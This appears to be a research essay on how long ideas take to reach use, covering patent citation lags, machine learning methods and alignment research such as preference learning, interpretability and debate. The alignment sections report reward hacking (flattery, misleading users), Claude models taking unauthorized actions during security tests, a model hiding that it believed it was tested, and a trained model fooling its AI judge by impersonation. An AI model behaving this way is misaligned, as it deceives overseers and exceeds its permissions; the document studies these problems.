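The average lag seems to fall by more than two thirds because the record doesn't yet include the slower uses of recent discoveries. The last column avoids this problem by counting only the first five years after discovery for every group.

The bias runs the other way if one sorts the data by year of use and the records start at a fixed date. Adams and colleagues' data begin in 1981, so a paper from 1985 could show citation lags of at most four years, while one from 1999 could show lags of up to 18. They noted that this makes the average lag rise automatically over time, so they averaged over the whole period instead.

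Growth in the number of papers can also make research seem to reach practical use faster, because it lowers the average age of the papers that patents cite. In the earlier example with an average lag of 15 years, raising the growth rate from 4% to 20% a year would lower that average age from about 11 years to about 5.5. Dorta-González and colleagues note that fast-changing technologies rely on newer science than established ones do. At least part of that difference could be because more of the literature in fast-changing fields is new.

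### Evidence of change

WIPO has the longest series, which measures the average time from an invention's first patent filing until a patent from another country cites it. The average was about 2.8 years in the early 1970s and less than 2 years by 2020. A fall from 2.8 years to just under 2 is about 30%. WIPO says the lag has halved, which would require an average of 1.4 years in 2020.

WIPO counted only citations made within five years of filing and left out the most recent inventions, so inventions that haven't been cited yet probably don't explain the fall. But the five-year limit also excludes every invention first cited after that, so the series can't show whether longer lags have shortened.

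WIPO attributes the shorter lags to online databases, automatic translation and cheaper communication. Lags have probably also shortened because more inventors are now in a position to make the first citation. Chinese patents, for example, cited 8% of the cited American inventions from 1991 to 2000 and 64% of those from 2011 to 2020. If citations arrive at random over ten years, the first of three comes after 2.5 years on average and the first of four after 2 years, even if no individual inventor is faster.

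The change also varied by field. In information and communication technology, the lag went from 5% shorter than average in 1970 to 15% shorter in 2020. In biopharmaceuticals, it was 10% shorter than average in the early 2000s but later became as much as 25% longer.

None of this measures the lag from basic research. WIPO reports an average of ten years between a paper and its first patent citation, but doesn't report whether that time has changed. Shortening the time between patents by less than a year would make little difference to that total.

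WIPO also reports a much greater acceleration in how quickly countries adopt new technologies. The telegraph and the automobile took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while WIPO says people now adopt new digital technologies within days. This lag starts only once the invention exists, so it excludes the research behind it.

The study by Wang and colleagues seems to show that patents have recently begun citing new research sooner. They measured the time from the posting of biology preprints, which are papers put online before journal review, to the filing of each patent that cited them. The average was 16.6 months for preprints posted from 2014 to 2019 and 10.8 months for those posted in 2020.

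The 2020 preprints had little time to show a longer lag. Wang and colleagues counted patents published by the end of 2022. Applications become public 18 months after filing, so the count was fairly complete only for patents filed by about mid-2021. That gave a preprint from January 2020 about 18 months to collect citations, and one from December 2020 about six. Earlier preprints had more time, but their average lag is also too low because it includes only preprints that patents had already cited, which were necessarily the fastest cases. Patents had cited only 1.24% of the preprints posted from 2014 to 2021.

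COVID-19 probably caused some real acceleration. Nearly half of the patent-cited preprints from 2020 and 2021 concerned the disease, and most of the patents that cited them covered tests, vaccines or treatments. Companies had an urgent problem and money to solve it, so this was an unusual case. (Wang and colleagues also give a median lag of 17 months for the 2020 group, which can't be right if, as they report, over 80% of the citations came within 15 months.)

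Preprints could shorten lags by reducing the wait for publication, but only slightly. The preprints in the study appeared about eight months before their journal versions, and nearly 70% of the patent citations to preprints came after the journal version was out. Adams and colleagues found that the most common citation lag was about three years between universities and 1.8 years within a single university, where colleagues can learn of results before publication. The difference suggests that publication delays add a little over a year, a small part of a 20-year lag.

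Adams and colleagues also provide no evidence of a trend. They found that companies cite university papers about as quickly as other universities do, and the most common lag is three years in both cases. In a later paper with the same main title, Adams and Clemmons (2013) reported an average lag of six years between papers from 1981 to 1999, which matches the earlier result because the mean is about twice the most common lag. Using data from 1980 to 2010, they found longer lags for more complex papers, older fields and slower publication, and shorter lags for larger teams. The aging of fields and the growth of teams would therefore have opposite effects on lags.

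Mansfield's surveys compared two periods, but the lag fell only from seven years to six, which could be due to chance. These studies therefore give no good evidence that the full lag from basic research to use has shortened, and most of their data predate substantial use of AI to speed up research.

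## From machine learning idea to deployed system

Machine learning methods have taken from a few months to more than 30 years to get from a first paper to a product. The transformer took about two years, while long short-term memory, the design it largely replaced in language models, took 18. Most of the slow methods were impractical until faster computers or companion methods became available. The difference in lags doesn't show that the field has sped up, because any method published in 2024 and in use by 2026 must have taken about two years or less.

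### Seven methods dated by the same rule

The table below gives two lags for each method, both starting with the first paper that stated the method, even if a later paper made it practical. The first lag ends at the earliest documented use in a product. The second ends at large-scale use, meaning a service that handles at least a million items a day or reaches at least a million people. Companies don't announce everything they use, so some true dates may be earlier.

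Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works backward from an error in the output to calculate how to adjust each connection. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates it to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, go back to a 1982 paper by Fukushima and Miyake. The first documented product to use both was a machine for reading bank checks. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio (1997) describe it in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, as do LeCun and colleagues (1998) in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*.

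A mixture of experts divides a network into specialized parts, with a gate that determines which to rely on for each input. Jacobs and colleagues proposed it in 1991, and Microsoft's *Breakthrough Z-Code Mixture of Experts models now live in Translator* (2022) announced its use in translation. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a design for processing sequences such as speech, in 1997. Danko (2015) announced its use for voicemail in *Neon prescription... or rather, New transcription for Google Voice*. Two months later, *Long Short-Term Memory dramatically improves Google Voice etc* (2015) reported that it was available to a billion users.

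In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models, which make an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a text in parallel. Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs* dates the transformer's use in web search to April 2019. In 2024, Shao and colleagues published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains a reasoning model by having it answer the same question several times and reinforcing the answers that score above the group's average. GRPO became famous through DeepSeek's R1 model, which the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka dates to January 2025.

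| Method | First paper | First product found | Large-scale use | Years to product | Years to large scale | Sources for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1963 | 1996 or earlier (check reader) | 1998 or earlier | 33 or less | 35 or less | Hooker; Le Cun and colleagues; LeCun and colleagues, 1998 |
| Convolutional networks | 1982 | 1996 (check reader) | 1998 | 14 | 16 | The same three |
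| Mixture of experts, in language products | 1991 | 2022 (Microsoft Translator) | 2025 or earlier (DeepSeek-R1) | 31 | 34 or less | Jacobs and colleagues; Microsoft; Raschka |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2015 (Google Voice) | 2015 (Google voice search) | 18 | 18 | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber; Danko; *Long Short-Term Memory dramatically improves Google Voice etc* |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2022 (image generators) | 2022 | 7 | 7 | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues; public releases of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion |
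| Transformer | 2017 | 2019 (Bing) | 2019 (Bing) | 2 | 2 | Vaswani and colleagues; Microsoft |
| GRPO | 2024 | 2025 or earlier (DeepSeek-R1) | 2025 | 1 or less | 1 | Shao and colleagues; Raschka |

For some recent methods, the lag between first paper and deployment can't be measured. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing how the model was trained, so there is no first paper to date the method from.

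### A neural network that read checks in 1996

A bank began using the check reader, a network with only about 90,000 adjustable parameters, in June 1996. Le Cun and colleagues report that the system read 50% of checks correctly, misread 1% and rejected the other 49%. That was enough to make it economically viable, since a machine that rejects the checks it is unsure of can save a lot of work even if it can't read them all. By 1998 it was reading several million checks a day.

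The lag to a first product was 14 years, or seven if counted from the 1989 paper that first trained a convolutional network by backpropagation. This fits awkwardly with the usual story that neural networks lay unused for decades. Hooker writes that most of the algorithmic parts of deep learning existed about three decades before researchers widely accepted it as a promising direction. That is also true, but it measures how long opinion in the field took to change. For 16 years after the check reader went into service, deep networks had a commercial use in banking while most computer vision researchers worked on something else.

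An idea can therefore be in use while it is out of favor with researchers. A survey of researchers in 2000 would have been a poor guide to whether convolutional networks worked, and the use of these networks to read checks would have given little indication of how soon they would become useful for other tasks.

### What the slow methods waited for

A lack of computing power held back the general use of neural networks longer than any other obstacle. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this slowly because it handles operations largely in sequence and can move only a limited amount of data to and from memory at a time. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, can do many simple multiplications at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google researchers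 used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Software was also an obstacle. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly programmed in LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules but are cumbersome for neural networks. Good tools for building neural networks appeared only in the early 2000s.

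LSTM shows how hard it is to separate these causes. From its launch in 2009, Google's voicemail transcription used Gaussian mixture models, a statistical method that had been the state of the art in speech recognition for over 30 years (Beaufays, 2015, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*). Google first replaced that method with deep networks in 2012, in voice search (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015, *Google voice search*). By then, 15 of LSTM's 18 years had passed. Engineers then had the chips, the software and a reason to try other designs, and Schalkwyk (2019) recalls in *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer* that new ones arrived every year.

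LSTM also needed additions. The version in Google's products used "forget gates", from 1999, and connectionist temporal classification, a training method from 2006. Under Mansfield's rule, which starts the lag at the last finding a product needed, the lag would be nine years instead of 18. Google also needed data, so it asked users to donate voicemails. The new system cut transcription errors by 49%.

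Diffusion models had a similar history over a shorter period. They attracted little attention until 2020, when Ho and colleagues used a simplified version to produce high-quality images. Products followed two years later, after researchers had greatly reduced the computation needed to run the models and trained them on huge collections of captioned images from the web.

Mixtures of experts took the longest to reach use of any method in the table with a firm product date. They save the most computation when a model is too large to run in full for every word, and few language models were that large before about 2020. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each word or part of a word. The version of the idea that works this way dates from a 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues. Counting from that paper would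 cut the lag to Microsoft's translator from 31 years to five. Microsoft called the architecture new in 2022.

The mixture-of-experts row in the table covers only language products because Google researchers had already described, in 2019, using the method to recommend videos on YouTube. A careful search might turn up earlier, obscure uses of the other methods too.

### What happened during the transformer's two years

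Microsoft's translation team documented how it turned a research result into a product. In March 2018 the team announced a system that matched human translators on Chinese news stories, but it was far too slow and computationally demanding to offer to customers. In November, Microsoft put some of the research into its Chinese and German services, describing it only as "next generation neural net architectures" (Microsoft, 2018). If these included transformers, the first product use came 17 months after the paper that introduced them. By June 2019 the new models covered nine languages and included transformers (Microsoft, *Neural Machine Translation Enabling Human Parity Innovations In the Cloud*, 2019).

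Little of the team's engineering work would appear in a history of the idea. The main step was to train a small "student" model to imitate the large one. A transformer can read a whole sentence at once but has to write the translation one word at a time, so the team replaced the half that writes with an older recurrent design, which was faster with no loss of quality. The engineers then had to filter bad translations out of the training data and get capital letters, dates and numbers right. For example, the model has to treat "CAT" like "cat" but must not confuse "US" with "us".

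Cost was the problem for Bing, because a cut-down transformer took 77 milliseconds per query on 20 processor cores, and a single improvement to search would have required tens of thousands of servers. Microsoft reported that running the model on graphics chips raised throughput 800-fold. By November 2019, seven months after first using transformers, Bing was applying them to every query worldwide. Google announced in October 2019 that it was using them in its search engine.

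The transformer needed the same hardware whose absence had delayed convolutional networks, but by 2017 that hardware was available. Companies could also compare the transformer with their existing systems and see the improvement within weeks.

### Methods adopted in 2025 and 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes unusually detailed accounts of its models, so we can tell when they first used a given method. The table draws on two of these accounts, *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Each lag in the table ends when a DeepSeek model first used the method, but other companies may have used some of the methods sooner. For example, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon in 2025.

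| Method | What it does | First paper | DeepSeek model | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several upcoming words at once | 2020 | V3, 2024 | 4 |
| Hash routing | Assigns words to experts by a fixed rule | 2021 | V4, 2026 | 5 |
| Hyper-connections | Widen the channel that carries information between layers | 2024 | V4, 2026 (modified) | 2 |
| Muon | Adjusts the parameters during training | 2024 | V4, 2026 | 2 |
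| YOCO | Lets upper layers reuse what lower layers have stored | 2024 | V4.1-Flash, 2026 (modified) | 2 |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | Stabilize hyper-connections | 2026 | V4, 2026 | under 1 |
| Engram | Adds a memory that the model looks things up in | 2026 | V4.1-Flash, 2026 | under 1 |

The median is two years. These methods are smaller than those in the first table, and most replace one part of a system that already works. An engineer can test a new part on a small model and drop it if it fails. DeepSeek's own researchers wrote the papers on the last two methods, so they knew what the product needed before they published. In medicine, too, industry involvement was associated with faster use.

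Adopting an idea can require fixing it first, as happened with hyper-connections. DeepSeek found that the original version often made training unstable in models with many layers. It fixed this by restricting the table of numbers that mixes the channels so that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. This prevents the mixing from amplifying a signal as it passes from layer to layer. The lag is two years from the original idea, or a few months from the version that worked.

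Methods also move quickly between companies. Upstage, a South Korean company, built its Solar Open 2 model largely on an attention method that Moonshot published in 2025, as Raschka reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. But progress doesn't always depend on new methods. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no algorithmic innovation in the later stages of the model's training, where DeepSeek instead improved its data and practice tasks.

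The two-year lags in the table are a poor guide to how long foundational alignment theory takes to reach practical use, because there was no existing system to add it to. LSTM and mixtures of experts are closer comparisons, although even their inventors could test them on small problems from the start.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, proposed the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one example. Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that they needed massively parallel machines, but the specialized computers of the period mostly suited logic programming, and those built for neural networks had too few customers to stay on the market. Neural networks succeeded in the 2000s thanks to chips designed for other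 purposes.

Hooker thinks the hardware lottery is getting worse. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chip designers therefore build for methods that customers already use. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for large matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about diffusion language models, which could fall behind because the industry builds its chips for transformers.

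The argument explains the delays in the first table fairly well, but it is hard to test because, as Hooker concedes, nobody can easily know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks may have failed because of the chips, or because they weren't much good. The hardware lottery also can't fully explain the delay in using neural networks, since the check reader ran profitably in 1996. Hardware limited how much networks could do, and researchers' low expectations probably limited how many people tried to find other uses for them.

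A similar lottery may affect alignment ideas. Researchers will find it harder to test a theory about systems that differ from today's language models, whatever the theory's merits.

### Gains that appear only at scale

An idea can also look unimpressive because nobody can yet test it at the scale where its benefits appear. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If an old method needs an amount of computation *C* to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*), then the new method's gain is *f*(*C*). Earlier studies had mostly treated this gain as a fixed number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with *C*.

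One experiment compared transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the computation that leading models used in 2017, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold. A researcher who had compared the two designs only at the modest level would have underestimated that advantage nearly tenfold.

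An earlier estimate put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and better balancing model size against the amount of training data contributed 3.7. Together these two changes give a factor of about 1,300, leaving only about 2.6 for everything else they counted. Many of the individual changes they tested contributed little. Combining changes also gave less than the product of their separate gains. In one experiment, the combined gain was 7.9 instead of the predicted 21.7.

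The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, which was small even by 2017 standards, and the trend may change in larger models. The difference between the two designs was still clear within the range tested.

If some ideas are useful only at large scale, how long they take to reach practical use depends partly on how fast the available computation grows. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, an idea that needs 1,000 times as much computation as anyone can use today would become feasible in about five years. If available computation only doubled each year, it would take about ten.

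The benefit of most methods doesn't depend much on scale. A modern transformer has the same basic design as an early one but better components, and its advantage was about the same at every size tested. Engineers can see the benefit of such components in a small experiment, which helps explain why they adopt them quickly.

### Brooks's ten to twenty years

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. His main example is neural networks, which he traces from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 to the language models of the 2020s.

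Only two of the seven methods in the first table, convolutional networks and LSTM, took 10 to 20 years to reach a product. Backpropagation and mixtures of experts may have taken over 30 years, and the other three took seven years or less. Brooks's estimate covers the time to a demonstration, which usually comes before a product, so the short lags are stronger evidence against it than the long lags are for it. Convolutional networks, for example, had a convincing demonstration by 1989, seven years after the 1982 paper.

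Brooks writes that once an idea is well established, there is often a gold rush in which major improvements on it arrive every six months or so. This could explain the short lags, since he could count GRPO and perhaps even the transformer as improvements on neural networks. That makes his estimate of 10 to 20 years more plausible but less useful for prediction, because it is often clear only afterward whether an idea was new or an improvement. If alignment theory is a new line of research, as the researchers who developed it in the 2010s intended, his estimate would apply to it.

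Brooks's estimate for deployment fits the table less well. He thinks software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, and cites Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. But Bing took seven months to go from its first transformer to using them for every query. Bing was probably faster because one company could replace a component of its own search engine without its users having to do anything, whereas thousands of organizations had to decide to switch to Linux.

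### Larger samples and missing failures

A table of famous methods can't show how often machine learning research gets used. Nobody seems to have tracked all the papers from a major conference into products, so the best systematic evidence comes from patents and public code.

*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* tracked 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on topics such as fairness, privacy and explainability. Patents had cited 97 of them, or 5.6%, with shares by topic ranging from 2.8% for accountability to 7.8% for sustainability. About half of the papers had a public code repository, but that share is probably too high for the field, because the researchers included some papers for having public code. A repository shows that someone can run the method, but not that anyone uses it in practice.

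The same study estimates, using survival analysis, that a paper takes more than eight years to reach a patent. It can't have observed a lag that long, because its papers start in 2015 and its patents end in 2022. The figure probably means that a paper's estimated chance of being cited in a patent within eight years is below 50%. Patents had cited only 5.6% of the papers, so most of the others may never be cited in one.

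In human-computer interaction, a neighboring field, patents cite papers that are 10.5 years old on average, according to *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023). The papers that inventors cited averaged 11.8 years old, and those that patent examiners added averaged six. The lag grew over time before leveling off, partly because the field's main conferences began in the 1980s and early patents had no old papers from them to cite.

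These lags are much longer than the transformer's two years, even though computer science is one of the fields closest to patents. This is partly because patents cite old papers long after an idea is first used, and partly because the transformer was exceptional. Its inventors worked at a company that could use it, and the University of Passau's *From Discovery to Impact* finds that patents cite a comparatively high share of AI papers from companies.

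Both tables include only methods that were adopted. For each one, researchers published many others that looked promising in a small experiment and went no further, and nobody has counted them. The tables also leave out any recent method that will take as long as LSTM did to be adopted.

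## What alignment research begun in the 2010s has yielded so far

The main lines of alignment research that began between about 2013 and 2018 are now roughly a decade old, and they form a small sample that can be followed forward from its start. Learning from human preferences reached products in about five years. Interpretability took up to nine years to be used in safety audits. Debate produced its first clear success in training only in 2026. The most mathematical work has so far led mainly to further mathematical research.

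A company uses an alignment method if it relies on the method to train, test or guard a system that people use, but the method succeeds only if it solves the problem it was meant for. In medicine, use and success go together to some extent, because regulators ask for evidence that a drug works before a company can sell it. AI companies can deploy, and have deployed, methods that only partly work.

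### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, so someone has to specify what earns a reward. This is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a task like cleaning a table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had people watch pairs of clips of the system's behavior, each clip one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

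If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, then

P(a person prefers clip 1) = e^*R*₁ ÷ (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the simulated robots and Atari games in the study. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons.

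OpenAI used the method in InstructGPT, which it offered to customers in January 2022, and in ChatGPT, which it released that November. The lag from the 2017 paper was about four and a half years to a product and five and a half to a mass-market one. But Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues had in 2012, and that their contribution was to make it work for much more complex behavior. Counted from 2012, the lag would be ten years. The method's formula comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on ranking by paired comparisons.

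The method achieved the 2017 paper's aim of training systems on goals that people can recognize but can't write down. Its record is mixed on a larger concern that the paper linked to this work, that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from what people want. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a system that trains against it for long enough learns to exploit its errors, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the results, since reward models and AI judges tend to score all three too highly. They also cite a 2025 finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback can make false answers more convincing.

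In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests. The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. These faults show that a method can spread through an entire industry without solving the problem it was meant to address, though they don't show that preference learning in particular failed, since companies train their models with many methods. A patent count or a survey like Mansfield's would record only that preference learning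 reached use.

### Interpretability

A neural network runs on billions of numbers set during training, not on rules that people wrote, and engineers can't tell from the numbers how it reaches an answer. Interpretability researchers try to work this out. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published an influential article on feature visualization, a technique that gives a clue to what a chosen part of a network detects by generating the image that activates it most strongly. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described "circuits", groups of connected parts that compute something together, such as a car detector that combines detectors for wheels and windows.

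A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes circuits hard to interpret. In 2023 researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to language models to address this problem. A sparse autoencoder represents the network's activity at each word as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, and ideally each feature has one meaning.

Anthropic used such features in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers usually find a worrying transcript, identify the features active in it, and can then look for the same features in other transcripts. They still find this "unwieldy" because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or word choice.

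The same audit used a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, which consists of two copies of a model trained together. One copy describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. In the audit, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could help the second copy but mislead a person. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

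In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The lag to a pre-release audit was nine years or less from feature visualization, and three years or less from the first sparse autoencoders for language models.

The team has largely stopped pursuing the original aim of fully explaining how a network works. Lindsey writes that it now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, and the need for something usable has grown, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*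 (2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Interpretability therefore reached practical use while two of its leading teams were scaling back their goals. The text-based tools may also owe less to a decade of work on circuits than to language models becoming good enough to describe things in words.

### Debate and amplification

Preference learning works only if people can tell good behavior from bad. In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed two ways to supervise systems on tasks too hard for people to judge.

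In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. In their example, the systems debate where to go on vacation, and one suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the last point in dispute, rather than compare every possible destination. The method depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

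A mathematical example shows how much a weak judge might achieve. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion, and her total is wrong. She must then give a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points out which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. A judge who can only check a single submitted answer is limited to the class NP.

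Theorists have since been repairing the 2018 proof, which assumed that an honest debater could carry out exponentially long computations. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps. A dishonest debater may also present an argument so complicated that an honest one knows it contains an error but can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later devised a protocol that handles this for a limited class of problems, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) covers the same class with a simpler protocol and a stronger guarantee.

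Experiments on debate started late because they needed language models that could hold a conversation. Models in 2018 did this poorly, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which had to name the digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time with one.

Experiments with text began in 2022. In the first, people debated questions about short stories, but the debates did not make judges more accurate. In a 2023 experiment, debates on the same questions did improve accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the 2023 researchers attributed the improvement to letting judges decide how long the debates lasted, not letting them read the story, and letting them question the debaters.

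The strongest result so far came in August 2026, when Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. Without a debate, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated another participant, such as the judge, and its accuracy was falling. The researchers then added a critic that earned more reward the less often the judge accepted the answer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because nobody would know when to stop training on a task with no answer key.

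Even this success depended on limiting critiques to at most 150 words, because a critic with no limit won nearly every debate by overwhelming the judge with text. The researchers think that debate training will by default teach the critic to fool the judge. In a similar study published around the same time, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the other team's problems were too easy for its model. Both studies used mathematics, where answers can be right or wrong, although debate is meant mostly for questions that nobody can check.

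The choice of judge may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a benefit only for people. This finding doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, because debate can stop a model from learning to cheat without improving the judge. But it weakens the case for replacing expensive human judges with cheaper AI ones.

Kenton and colleagues call their work an early step and report no use of debate in a released model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that a developer might one day make for a system's safety and lists the gaps in that argument. In a post about the sketch, the UK AI Security Institute said it would build a research agenda around those gaps.

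Amplification has progressed less. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person break a hard question into easier ones, give those to copies of the AI system, and combine the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more capable helpers in the next round. They tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network, with a simple program in place of the person. The system needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. They conceded that these tests don't show whether people can break up real questions in the same way.

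Companies now use AI models to help supervise other AI models. This partly resembles amplification, but a model that only scores answers leaves out the central step of breaking the question into parts.

### Adversarial robustness

In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that a neural network could misidentify a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers responded with many defenses, including adversarial training, which adds such altered examples to the training data. The language model version of the problem is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

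Companies now commonly attack their own models before release and add filters around them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes classifiers that guard against weapons misuse and an automated system, finished in October 2026, that searches for ways past them. The company was paying outsiders to look for jailbreaks as recently as September, so it evidently doesn't consider the problem solved.

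The lag from 2013 to such safeguards is at most 13 years, but the starting date is debatable because spammers were altering messages to get past filters long before then. The weakness also appears outside security. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge was a neural network, and the model in training produced text that fooled the judge without any human attacker involved.

### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, announced its research agenda on December 23, 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda covers how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal predictor that observes the world from outside. Soares and Fallenstein asked, for instance, what the equivalent would be for an AI system that is part of the world it predicts.

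Their criteria favored problems whose solutions would take a long time to reach practical use. They left out topics that many researchers were already studying, such as proving that a program is correct, and topics that ordinary AI research would probably deal with anyway. They also wanted tools that would help specifically with aligned systems. Problems that ordinary research will not solve often don't arise in existing systems yet, so nobody has an immediate use for the solutions.

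The best-known result is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Standard probability theory is little help because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016) treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Roughly, a reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

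This condition has many consequences. For example, suppose that every statement in a long series is true but each takes years to prove. A trader who spots the pattern can keep buying shares in the statements for less than $1, and will profit without limit unless the prices rise toward $1. A logical inductor must therefore learn the pattern too, often long before it could check the individual statements.

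The researchers gave an algorithm that meets the condition, which proves that such a reasoner can exist, but the algorithm is not a practical program. The work's clearest influence so far is on other theory. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and builds on it to develop a theory of betting on a wider range of statements.

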